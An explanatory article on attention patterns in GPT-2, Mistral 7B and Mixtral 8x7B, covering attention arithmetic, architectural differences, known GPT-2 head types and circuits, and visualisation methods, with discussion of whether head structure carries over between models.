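# Attention patterns in GPT-2, Mistral and Mixtral, and whether their structure generalises

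## What is an attention pattern, and how do the three models differ?

An attention pattern, or attention map, is a table of numbers that a language model computes for one text in one attention head, a small unit that carries information between words. The table gives the weight that each piece of the text places on itself and on every earlier piece. Researchers draw these tables as grids of light and dark squares and use them to work out what a head does. Much of what they have learned this way comes from GPT-2, a family of four models that OpenAI released in 2019. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in 2023, are larger and compute attention differently, so they offer a small test of whether the findings hold for language models in general or only for GPT-2.

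### From text to prediction

All three models are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Each token keeps its own running vector, called the residual stream, through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no computation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score per vocabulary entry, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

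Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Only the attention part moves information from one token to another. If the word "cat" affects what the model predicts after "sat", the influence went through at least one attention head. This is why people who want to understand these models spend so much time on attention maps.

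Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what a head does. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the first draws on the second. The value holds what the head will pass along. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of K, the attention pattern is

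A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the head dimension, the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by √d stops these scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. Before the softmax, a causal mask replaces every score for a later token with minus infinity, so that no token can draw on text that comes after it. The softmax then works along each row: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total. Every weight ends up between 0 and 1, every row sums to 1, and the masked cells become 0.

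In this example, a head with d = 4 processes the text "The cat sat", and the query for "sat" is (1, 2, 0, 1). The numbers are invented, and real heads use 64 or 128 dimensions.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| cat | (0, 2, 1, 2) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| sat | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |

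The exponentials add up to about 30.2, and 20.09 divided by 30.2 is 0.67. So "sat" draws two thirds of its input in this head from "cat". If the query for "cat" is (1, 0, 1, 0), the same arithmetic gives the middle row of the complete map:

| | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **sat** | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The top row of an attention pattern is always 1 followed by zeros in these models, because the first token can attend only to itself.

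The head now mixes the value vectors in these proportions. For "sat", it adds together 0.09 of the value for "The", 0.67 of the value for "cat" and 0.24 of the value for "sat". An output matrix maps the sum back to the full width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the running vector for "sat". Textbooks usually describe this last step as joining the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and summing the outputs. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, so we can describe what a single head contributes.

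### Where to attend and what to copy

The query and key matrices only ever act together, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues use this to split a head into two circuits. The QK circuit (query-key) combines the first pair and determines where the head attends. The OV circuit (output-value) combines the second pair and determines what the head copies from there and how it writes it into the stream. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the head's output for token i is

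Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

with aᵢⱼ the weight in row i and column j of the map, xⱼ the running vector of token j as the head reads it, and W_OV the product of the value and output matrices. The sum covers token i and everything before it.

An attention map shows only the attention weights aᵢⱼ. Two heads can have exactly the same row, 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, while one makes the word "cat" more likely to come up again and the other makes it less likely. This happens when their QK circuits produce the same weights on this text but their OV circuits have opposite effects. Any claim about a head's function therefore needs evidence about both circuits.

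Attention patterns also need careful reading because the vectors xⱼ change from layer to layer. In the first layer, the vector at "cat" holds little besides the word "cat". By layer 20, it has collected the output of many heads and feed-forward layers, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that residual streams often reserve space for information about other tokens. A dark square in a late layer therefore means that the head drew on the position of "cat", but the information there may have come from elsewhere in the sentence.

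Both circuits also use only a small part of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the QK circuit is a 768 by 768 matrix, but it passes through only 64 dimensions, so a head can respond to at most a twelfth of the stream's dimensions. In Mistral 7B, the limit is 128 of 4,096 dimensions, or one in 32.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the split into circuits on very simple transformers, with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. They also left out biases (constants that a layer adds after multiplying) and normalisation (a rescaling of each vector before it enters a layer). The algebra for a single head carries over to GPT-2 easily, but it's much less certain that one can follow a computation through dozens of layers with feed-forward parts in between. They acknowledge that feed-forward layers had been hard to understand.

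### The models side by side

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) and *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) list the dimensions of the two Mistral AI models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the settings of the small version of GPT-2. Most of the remaining details come from configuration files on Hugging Face, where most researchers download open models.

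| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2019 | November 2019 | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 47 billion (13 billion active per token) |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 32 | 32 |
| Query heads per layer | 12 | 25 | 32 | 32 |
| KV heads per layer | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| **Query heads in all** | **144** | **1,200** | **1,024** | **1,024** |
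| Head dimension | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Width | 768 | 1,600 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Position encoding | learned vector for each position | learned vector for each position | rotary, base 10,000 | rotary, base 1,000,000 |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Attention biases | yes | yes | no | no |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 50,257 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token | same as end-of-text token; not added by default | same as end-of-text token; not added by default | separate token; added by default | separate token; added by default |
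| Context length | 1,024 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Attention window | whole context | whole context | 4,096 | whole context |
| Feed-forward type | one network, GELU | one network, GELU | one network, SwiGLU | eight SwiGLU experts, two per token |

Each query head produces its own map for every text, so the number of maps per text is the number of layers times the number of query heads per layer. That is 12 × 12 = 144 for GPT-2 small, 48 × 25 = 1,200 for GPT-2 XL, and 32 × 32 = 1,024 for both Mistral and Mixtral. At Mixtral's full context, each map has about 537 million unmasked cells, so there are too many for researchers to inspect them all.

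The largest change to attention itself is in the row for KV heads. In GPT-2, every query head has its own keys and values, which is called multi-head attention (MHA). Mistral and Mixtral use grouped-query attention (GQA), in which four query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. "Head" alone nearly always means a query head, because each query head has its own attention map.

The models also differ in how they represent word order. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. The Mistral models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between the two tokens. Mistral 7B also has a sliding window, a mask that lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens in each layer.

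Mixtral's feed-forward layers are a mixture of experts (MoE). Each has eight networks, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The attention layers have no experts. Within a feed-forward network, GELU is a smooth non-linear function, and SwiGLU adds a second branch that scales the output of the first. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and RMSNorm skips the subtraction.

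Small differences in how people load the models can also change an attention map. GPT-2's Hugging Face configuration uses the same token for BOS and end-of-text. The standard tokenizer does not add this token before a text, but some research software does, so two published GPT-2 maps of the same sentence may have different first columns. Mistral's tokenizer normally adds a BOS token that is used only to mark the start of a text.

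Papers that refer to Mistral 7B may mean different versions of it. The table describes the first version. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a later version for conversation, which has a context of 32,000 tokens and no sliding window. Sources also give three different length limits for the first version. Jiang and colleagues give a context of 8,192 tokens, the configuration file on Hugging Face allows 32,768 positions, and the default in Hugging Face's *Mistral* documentation is 131,072. The last figure is 32 layers times a window of 4,096, the furthest that information could travel in theory by moving one window per layer.

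Mixtral's window has caused more confusion. Jiang and colleagues state that the model supports a "fully dense context length of 32k tokens", which rules out a sliding window. Hugging Face's *Mixtral* page nevertheless lists sliding-window attention among the features that Mixtral shares with Mistral 7B, although the settings further down the page leave it off. The software once applied a window of 4,096 tokens unless the configuration file switched it off. TimeRobber, posting as a member of Mistral AI, corrected the base model's file on 14 December 2023 in *Update config.json*, and later made the same correction for the instruction-tuned version in *Fix regression*. A separate code library, easydel, still defaults to 4,096 for Mixtral. The wrong setting makes no difference on a text of a few hundred tokens, but on one longer than 4,096 tokens it would leave blank areas in the map that the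 real model doesn't have.

The table includes GPT-2 XL because it helps show whether size could explain a difference between Mistral and GPT-2 small. XL has the same design as GPT-2 small but four times the layers, and it has more heads than Mistral 7B. But Mistral AI changed the position encoding, key sharing, normalisation and training data all at once, so a simple comparison between the two families can't show which change produced a given difference.

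### Why compare models this old?

As of December 2026, all of these models are well behind the state of the art. Mistral AI retired Mixtral 8x7B on 30 March 2025, according to the company's *Mixtral 8x7B* page. But anyone can still download the weights of all four, which matters more here than performance because drawing an attention map requires running the model and reading numbers from the middle of the calculation. A company that offers its model only as an online service normally returns text, not the attention maps.

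Most of the earlier work is also on GPT-2. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this kind of research, supports more than 40 open models and uses GPT-2 small in its introduction. But GPT-2 is a poor guide to how people build models today. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 138 entries in a gallery of language models by the type of attention they use. At the start of December 2026, 96 of them used grouped-query attention or a close relative, and only four, including GPT-2 XL, used classic multi-head attention as their main mechanism. The gallery is one person's selection and counts several models from the same family separately, but a gap of 96 to 4 leaves little doubt that the field has moved away from classic multi-head attention.

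Mistral 7B and Mixtral add that shared-key design to the comparison at a size that a university group can handle, but they don't represent all later models. Another 36 entries in the gallery, including Mistral AI's own Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Large 4, use multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. However, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds models from GPT-2 to 2025 surprisingly similar in structure and calls the changes to position encoding, key sharing and activation functions "minor refinements". That may be a fair description of the architecture, but models with similar architectures don't necessarily learn the same attention heads in training.

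### Three senses of "generalise"

People who claim that attention structure generalises can mean quite different things by it.

The weakest claim is that structure generalises by kind, meaning that the same sorts of head exist in each model. The standard example is the induction head. When a name such as "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to the earlier "Curie", the token that followed the first "Marie". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in their two-layer models. If GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B each have at least one, induction heads generalise by kind between them.

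Generalising by proportion is a stricter condition, which requires a given kind of head to make up a similar share of all heads in each model. Suppose that 9 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were induction heads, or 6.25% (an invented figure). The same share would mean 75 heads in GPT-2 XL and 64 in Mistral 7B. If Mistral 7B also had only nine, induction heads would generalise as a kind but not by proportion. Such counts depend heavily on how a researcher decides whether a head belongs to a kind, so comparing shares requires the same test and cut-off in every model.

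Structure generalises by place if heads of the same kind sit at the same layer and head numbers, for example if the second head in layer 6 were an induction head in both models. A match in head numbers between GPT-2 and Mistral would be a coincidence. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two GPT-2 heads along with their matrices wouldn't change the model's behaviour. In Mistral, a swap also has to preserve the groups of heads that share keys. Layer numbers do matter, because layers run in sequence, but GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Mistral has 32. It is therefore sensible to compare layers by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 6 in GPT-2 small then corresponds to layer 16 in Mistral.

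Mistral and Mixtral both have 32 layers with 32 heads each, so heads at the same position can be compared directly. A match would be weak evidence that a pattern is general, because Mixtral appears to derive from Mistral 7B through upcycling, in which developers copy a trained model's feed-forward layers to make the experts and then train further. If so, Mixtral started with Mistral's attention heads already in position, and this shared starting point could explain the match. The three models are then probably two independent cases, GPT-2 and the Mistral pair, and a finding that holds in all three has passed one independent test rather than two.

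## What did attention maps show in GPT-2?

For each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, averaged the attention maps across many sentences. They sampled 100,000 sentences from 10,000 articles in English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data, and used 10,000 of the sentences for their measurements. The sentences averaged only 27.7 tokens, so the results describe GPT-2 on short pieces of encyclopaedic prose.

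### Distance, grammar and the first token

On average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and some heads gave it more than 97%. Vig and Belinkov interpreted the first token as where heads attend by default when no other token is relevant. They excluded this attention from their other measurements, which therefore describe only the remaining 43%.

To find out how far back a head reaches, they averaged the distance between the attending token i and the attended token j, weighted by attention:

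D = Σ aᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ aᵢⱼ

In the invented map for "The cat sat", excluding the first column leaves weights of 0.27, 0.67 and 0.24. The 0.67 spans one token and the others span none, so D is 0.67 / 1.18, or about 0.6 tokens. In GPT-2 small, D was greatest in the deepest layers, but it didn't increase steadily with depth. It was higher in layers 0 and 1 than in layers 2 to 4, probably because many heads in those first two layers spread attention thinly over the whole sentence. D also varied a lot between heads in the same layer.

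The parts of speech that heads attend to also vary with depth. The five heads that attend most to determiners, such as "the", are all in the first four layers, while the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three. Some heads specialise strongly. Head 9.0 (layer 9, head 0, both counted from zero) gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with 21% for the average head. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than double the average share of attention.

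The result on grammar is weaker. A dependency relation links a word to the word it depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. Vig and Belinkov calculated the share of each head's attention that connects such pairs. They report the best alignment in the middle layers, but the peak is at layers 2 to 4 of 12, closer to the start. Alignment is also affected by distance. In this corpus, adjacent tokens have a 42% chance of a dependency relation, compared with 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. Head 4.11 has the highest alignment, 0.42, but it attends to the previous token regardless of the text, so it needs no sensitivity to grammar to get that score. Across all heads, alignment and distance have a correlation of −0.73, so a repeat of this measurement on Mistral should correct for distance.

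### The classic types of head

Vig and Belinkov also looked up the sentences that produced the strongest single weights in each head. Head 5.1 linked words in repeated phrases, 10.10 linked acronyms to the phrases that they abbreviate, and 11.2 linked commas to the place name before them. Other researchers have since turned observations like these into named types. Five of them come up again and again:

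| Type | Where a token attends | What the head writes | Shape in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | the token just before it | which token came before | a stripe directly below the diagonal |
| Duplicate-token head | an earlier copy of the same token | that the token is a repeat, and where the first copy was | a stripe further down, at the distance between the copies |
| Induction head | the token after an earlier copy | a higher score for that token | the same stripe, one cell closer to the diagonal |
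| Name-mover head | a name earlier in the sentence | a higher score for that name | a dark cell where the row of the last token meets the name's column |
| Successor head | an item in a series, such as "Monday" | a higher score for the next item, "Tuesday" | none of its own |

The stripes are easiest to see on text without any meaning. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, so that only position and repetition could affect the maps. On this input, a duplicate-token head produces a stripe 100 cells from the diagonal, and an induction head produces one 99 cells away. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest previous-token scores of the model's 144 heads, which confirms what Vig and Belinkov saw in 4.11 on ordinary sentences. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three for duplicates, and 5.5 and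 6.9 were among the top five for induction.

Successor heads need a different test, because a head that copies "Monday" and a head that turns it into "Tuesday" can have the same attention map. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, therefore define the type without using attention weights. They calculate what a head would write if it attended entirely to one token, by passing the token's vector through the first feed-forward layer, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. If "Monday" raises the score for "Tuesday" more than for any other day, the head passes the test for "Monday". A successor head passes for more than half of a set of numbers, days, months and letters.

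Researchers have since described more types of attention head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists heads that compare numbers and heads that retrieve passages from long texts, among others.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Induction heads are the best-understood type, and they depend on previous-token heads. Consider the sequence "map tin owl sky tin". After the first "tin" came "owl", so a model that continues the pattern should predict "owl" again. But a head at the second "tin" can't find "owl" by comparing the two tokens, because they have nothing in common. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads in different layers solve this problem:

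1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the token after it. The vector at "owl" now contains both "owl" and a record that "tin" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "tin". It computes its keys from the records, so the query matches the key at "owl", and "owl" gets most of the attention.
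3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "owl" into the stream at the second "tin". This raises the score for "owl" as the next token.

| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head | Matches the query "tin"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | map | map (it can attend only to itself) | no |
| 2 | tin | map | no |
| 3 | owl | tin | **yes** |
| 4 | sky | owl | no |
| 5 | tin | sky | no |

If nothing matches, the induction head attends to the first token and has almost no effect. When there is a match, the dark square in its map is on the token it predicts. The previous-token head's map is much less informative. It shows only a stripe below the diagonal, and does not show that another head uses this information a layer or more later.

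GPT-2 could also have learned a different method. Because it adds position vectors to the residual stream, one head could pass on the position of the first "tin" and another could attend to the position after it. Models with rotary positions can't do this. Wang and colleagues looked for this method in GPT-2 small, using the sentences described in the next part, and found no significant effect. They did find that heads 2.2 and 4.11 influence the keys of the induction heads, as expected from the three steps.

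The usual definition of an induction head comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching is enough, because nearly all heads contribute something to copying. Induction heads could then be identified from attention maps alone, which show prefix matching but not copying. However, it seems safer to check both, because Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the score of the correct next token on the same kind of text.

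In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small respond differently to the length of a match. Head 5.5 gives about 0.7 of its attention to the predicted token even when only one preceding token matches. Head 5.1 gives less than 0.3 in that case, but over 0.7 when two or more tokens match. They then took real passages with a longer match and changed one token, so that only a single token still matched. The average weight in 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 stayed at 0.43. This explains why head 5.1, which Vig and Belinkov had linked to repeated phrases, responded to phrases and not to single repeated words.

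Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones, and that they provide most of a large model's ability to learn from its context. Their evidence for that broader claim is causal in small models but only correlational in large ones. The idea of looser matching has support from HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads that Anthropic described on its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026. In HeadVis, "fuzzy" induction looks like ordinary induction over features, which are meaningful directions in the model's internal vectors, instead of over exact tokens.

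### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang and colleagues traced how 26 heads work together on one task, indirect-object identification. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue it with "Mary". GPT-2 small scores the correct name higher than the other name in 99.3% of cases. The correct name's logit (its score before the softmax) is on average 3.56 higher than the other's.

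They used two kinds of intervention. In a knockout, they replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is repeated but keeps the grammar. In path patching, they ran the model on an original sentence and a three-name version of it. They then inserted one head's output from the three-name version, but only along the route to a chosen target, such as the final scores or another head's queries. If the preference for "Mary" drops, that route matters. They started at the output and worked backwards, and sorted the heads they found into seven classes:

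| Class | Heads | Attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | each token to the one before | record that "John" came before the next token |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" to first "John" | signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" to the token after the first | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" to second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
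| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" to "Mary" | raise the score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" to "Mary" | lower the score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | raise the score for "Mary" after a knockout of the name movers |

The evidence for the heads' individual roles is good. The name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues ran names through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The evidence for the four S-inhibition heads is even stronger. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles changed the score difference from 3.55 to −3.16, which made GPT-2 choose "John".

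The evidence that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism is much weaker. The circuit keeps 87% of the score difference when every other head is knocked out. But a version with only 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative heads and three others, comes even closer to the full model, so this test can't identify the right set. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09. GPT-2 evidently has other ways to do the task, and it also needs its feed-forward layers, which this analysis doesn't explain.

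The circuit did help predict mistakes. It relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary a second time. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%.

### What has changed since 2022

Researchers still use the circuit as a reference. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for example, starts from the published groups of heads and examines whether circuits explain a model's errors. But later work has revised several parts of the account.

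The S-inhibition heads help the model avoid the repeated name by passing on a position signal, which is mostly whether that name came before or after "and". Wang and colleagues, who found the signal, had originally expected it to be mainly the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from altered sentences. When they changed all the names and added filler at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the score difference remained, measured against deleting the output altogether. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left 43%.

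They also found that the name "S-inhibition" is only partly right. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", head 8.6 helps by increasing attention to "Mary" as well as by reducing attention to "John". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence and finds that the circuits cluster by sentence format, which makes it doubtful that GPT-2 has a single circuit for the task.

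*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a better explanation of the negative name movers. It studied one of these heads, 10.7, across GPT-2's whole training distribution. If earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the text, 10.7 lowers that token's score, which stops the model from copying too readily. Lowering the score for "Mary" is one instance. This account explains 76.9% of the head's impact.

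The findings on backup heads are less settled. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%. They suggested that training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, had made GPT-2 robust to such damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether this kind of self-repair is real, and tests it in the same circuit by altering heads 9.6 and 9.9 in graded amounts.

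Even the size of the circuit may depend on the training run. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that a Stanford project trained from different random seeds. (The project is called Mistral but is unrelated to Mistral AI.) With a cut-off of 0.95 on the paper's scale, OpenAI's model needs four heads for the task and the Stanford models need two or three. These numbers aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 26, because the two papers define a circuit differently. But the variation between models is a reason not to treat one trained copy of GPT-2 as typical of its design.

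### What all 144 heads do

In most of this research, people started with a particular behaviour and looked for the heads that produced it. Kissane and colleagues instead inspected every head in GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a long vector as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. For each layer, they joined the outputs of the 12 heads, taken before the output matrix, into one vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoders reconstructed this vector from an average of 3 to 21 active features, depending on the layer. Of 30 randomly chosen features per layer, about 80% had a meaning a person could recognise.

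Each feature is also a list of 768 numbers, so it splits into 12 slices of 64, one per head. The length of a head's slice, divided by the sum of all 12 lengths, estimates how much of the feature comes from that head. For each head, one of the researchers took the ten features with the largest share and checked by hand whether they had something in common.

This method examines what heads write rather than where they attend, so it is a useful check on the earlier labels. It recovered many of them, including previous-token and induction heads, the duplicate-token head 3.0, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the successor head 9.1. It also found changes across layers broadly similar to those Vig and Belinkov reported. Features in layers 0 to 3 mostly concern single words and word pairs, and become more abstract up to layer 9. The last layer returns mainly to grammatical adjustments.

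Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features. Another 8 had one or two exceptions, 4 had two clear groups, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of heads are "polysemantic", meaning that they do several unrelated jobs. For example, the features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. To confirm this without autoencoders, they removed the head, which did more damage on each task than removing any other head in layer 10.

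The exact figure depends on judgement. If the 8 heads with minor exceptions count as having one job, the share with several falls to about 85%. The annotator also classed head 5.10 as mixed because its ten features covered unrelated topics, although they could all be described as tracking context. But ten features are a small sample, and a head that looks simple may have other jobs that the sample missed. The broad conclusion that most heads have several jobs doesn't depend on these details. Gould and colleagues found a similar case in Pythia-1.4B, where a successor head also completes acronyms.

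A catalogue that gives each attention head one label can miss some of what a head does. Head 10.10 is an acronym head in Vig and Belinkov's study and a backup name mover in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Head 11.2 attends from commas to place names in the first study and is also a backup name mover in the second. Head 10.2 is another backup name mover, and it also copies digits and completes web addresses. These labels may all be correct, since each describes what a head did on a particular kind of text. A comparison with Mistral should therefore run the same tests on every head in both models and count how many heads pass each one. One head can pass several tests, so the percentages for different types may add up to more than 100%.

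## Which ways of drawing attention still work on Mistral and Mixtral?

Methods that need only the attention weights work on Mistral and Mixtral as they do on GPT-2, because all three models produce the same kind of table of weights. Methods that also use the queries, keys or word vectors need changes, because Mistral AI changed those parts. The amount of data is often a bigger problem, since one long text can produce more than two terabytes of attention weights.

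### Drawing the weights directly

Heatmaps, the usual grids of light and dark squares, work whatever the model's design. TransformerLens' *Main Demo Notebook* draws every head in layer 0 of GPT-2 from an array with three indices: the head, the attending token and the attended token. Mistral's array has the same indices. The heatmap browser *pattern lens* can show maps from several models side by side.

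Attention maps of long texts are harder to draw. On a screen 1,024 pixels high, a map of 32,768 tokens has 32 rows for every pixel, so the software must merge each block of 32 by 32 cells into one pixel. An induction head's stripe is one cell wide and fills at most 32 of the 1,024 cells in a block. If the software averages each block, a stripe with weights of 1 fades to about 0.03. Taking the largest value in each block keeps the stripe visible, but a single stray high weight looks the same as a whole segment of stripe.

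A heatmap also makes it hard to see which word attends to which. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, a free viewer whose head view writes the text in two columns and draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to. Thicker lines show larger weights, and each head has its own colour. Vig used it on GPT-2 small with "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by a sentence starting with "She" or "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor", which suggests that gender stereotypes affect how the model links pronouns to people.

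BertViz's model view draws a thumbnail of every head in a grid, with one row per layer. Vig's printed example for BERT, a 2018 Google model, shows only 24 of its 144 heads. Mistral's grid would have 1,024 thumbnails, so it makes sense to view a few layers at a time. Otherwise both views work unchanged on Mistral and Mixtral because, according to the BertViz documentation, they need only a list of tokens and the attention weights that a Hugging Face model returns.

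### Drawing queries and keys

BertViz's third view, the neuron view, carries over poorly to Mistral and Mixtral. For a chosen token, it shows every number in the query and in each key, the products of matching numbers, their sum and the final attention weight. Vig used it to explain head 1.10 in GPT-2 small, where attention declines steadily with distance. The queries were nearly identical for every token after the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the text, and a few of the 64 elements in the vectors seemed to produce most of the decline.

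BertViz's neuron view needs queries and keys, which Hugging Face's models don't return, so it works only on the modified copies of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that BertViz includes. A programmer could write a Mistral version, but rotary position embeddings mix the numbers within each query and key in pairs, by an amount that depends on the token's position. A single number therefore wouldn't have the stable role it has in GPT-2.

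Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, used queries and keys to show how a head behaves on many sentences at once. Their tool plots each token twice, as a query and as a key, and a technique such as t-SNE flattens the 64 dimensions to two or three. The aim is for a query to lie close to the keys it attends to. But attention depends on dot products and not on distance, so Yeh and colleagues first adjust the vectors in two ways that leave the attention weights unchanged:

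1. They add the same vector v to every key. The score of query q with key kⱼ changes from q·kⱼ to q·kⱼ + q·v. The extra term is the same all along the row, and the softmax ignores a constant that is added to a whole row. They can therefore move the cloud of keys on top of the cloud of queries.
2. They multiply all queries by a number c and divide all keys by c. Every dot product stays the same, but the two clouds become more similar in size. This matters in GPT-2, where many heads have much longer keys than queries or the reverse.

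To test the result, they calculated the rank correlation between distance and dot product, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher dot products. The average was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2 small, so distance is a less reliable guide to the dot product in GPT-2. Flattening the vectors distorts distances further, and one of the researchers who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust the shapes.

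AttentionViz should work on Mistral, but it would have to be changed to take the queries and keys after rotation. The first adjustment is valid only then. If it were made before rotation, the model would then rotate v by a different amount at each position, and the extra term would no longer be constant along the row. With rotated queries and keys, though, copies of the same word at different positions may land in different parts of the plot.

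The known shapes may not carry over either. In BERT, a spiral indicated a head that attends to neighbouring tokens. Yeh and colleagues connect the spiral to the position vectors that BERT, unlike Mistral, adds to its input.

The method is also slow. For a model with 144 heads, preparing 200 sentences (about 10,000 points per head) took around three hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, Mistral's 1,024 heads would take about 21 hours, before accounting for its queries and keys being twice as long.

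### Turning a head into a list of words

Another method uses a head's matrices instead of its attention maps. In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick multiplies a word's vector by a head's QK circuit to get another vector of the same length. The words whose vectors are most similar to the result indicate what the head would match with the original word.

McCormick's *Patterns and Messages* applies this to GPT-2 small, using the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run". For the word "home" in layer 0, head 0.0 gives baseball terms such as "pitchers" and "Cubs", head 0.8 gives "mortgage" and "investor", and head 0.1 gives variants of "home" itself. Such clear lists were uncommon, and McCormick rarely found a case where the matching words, the actual attention and the head's output all made sense together.

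The method works best on models that use the same word vectors to read words in and to score predictions, as GPT-2 does. Mistral and Mixtral use separate sets, according to Hugging Face's documentation, and McCormick is unsure whether the method can work on such models.

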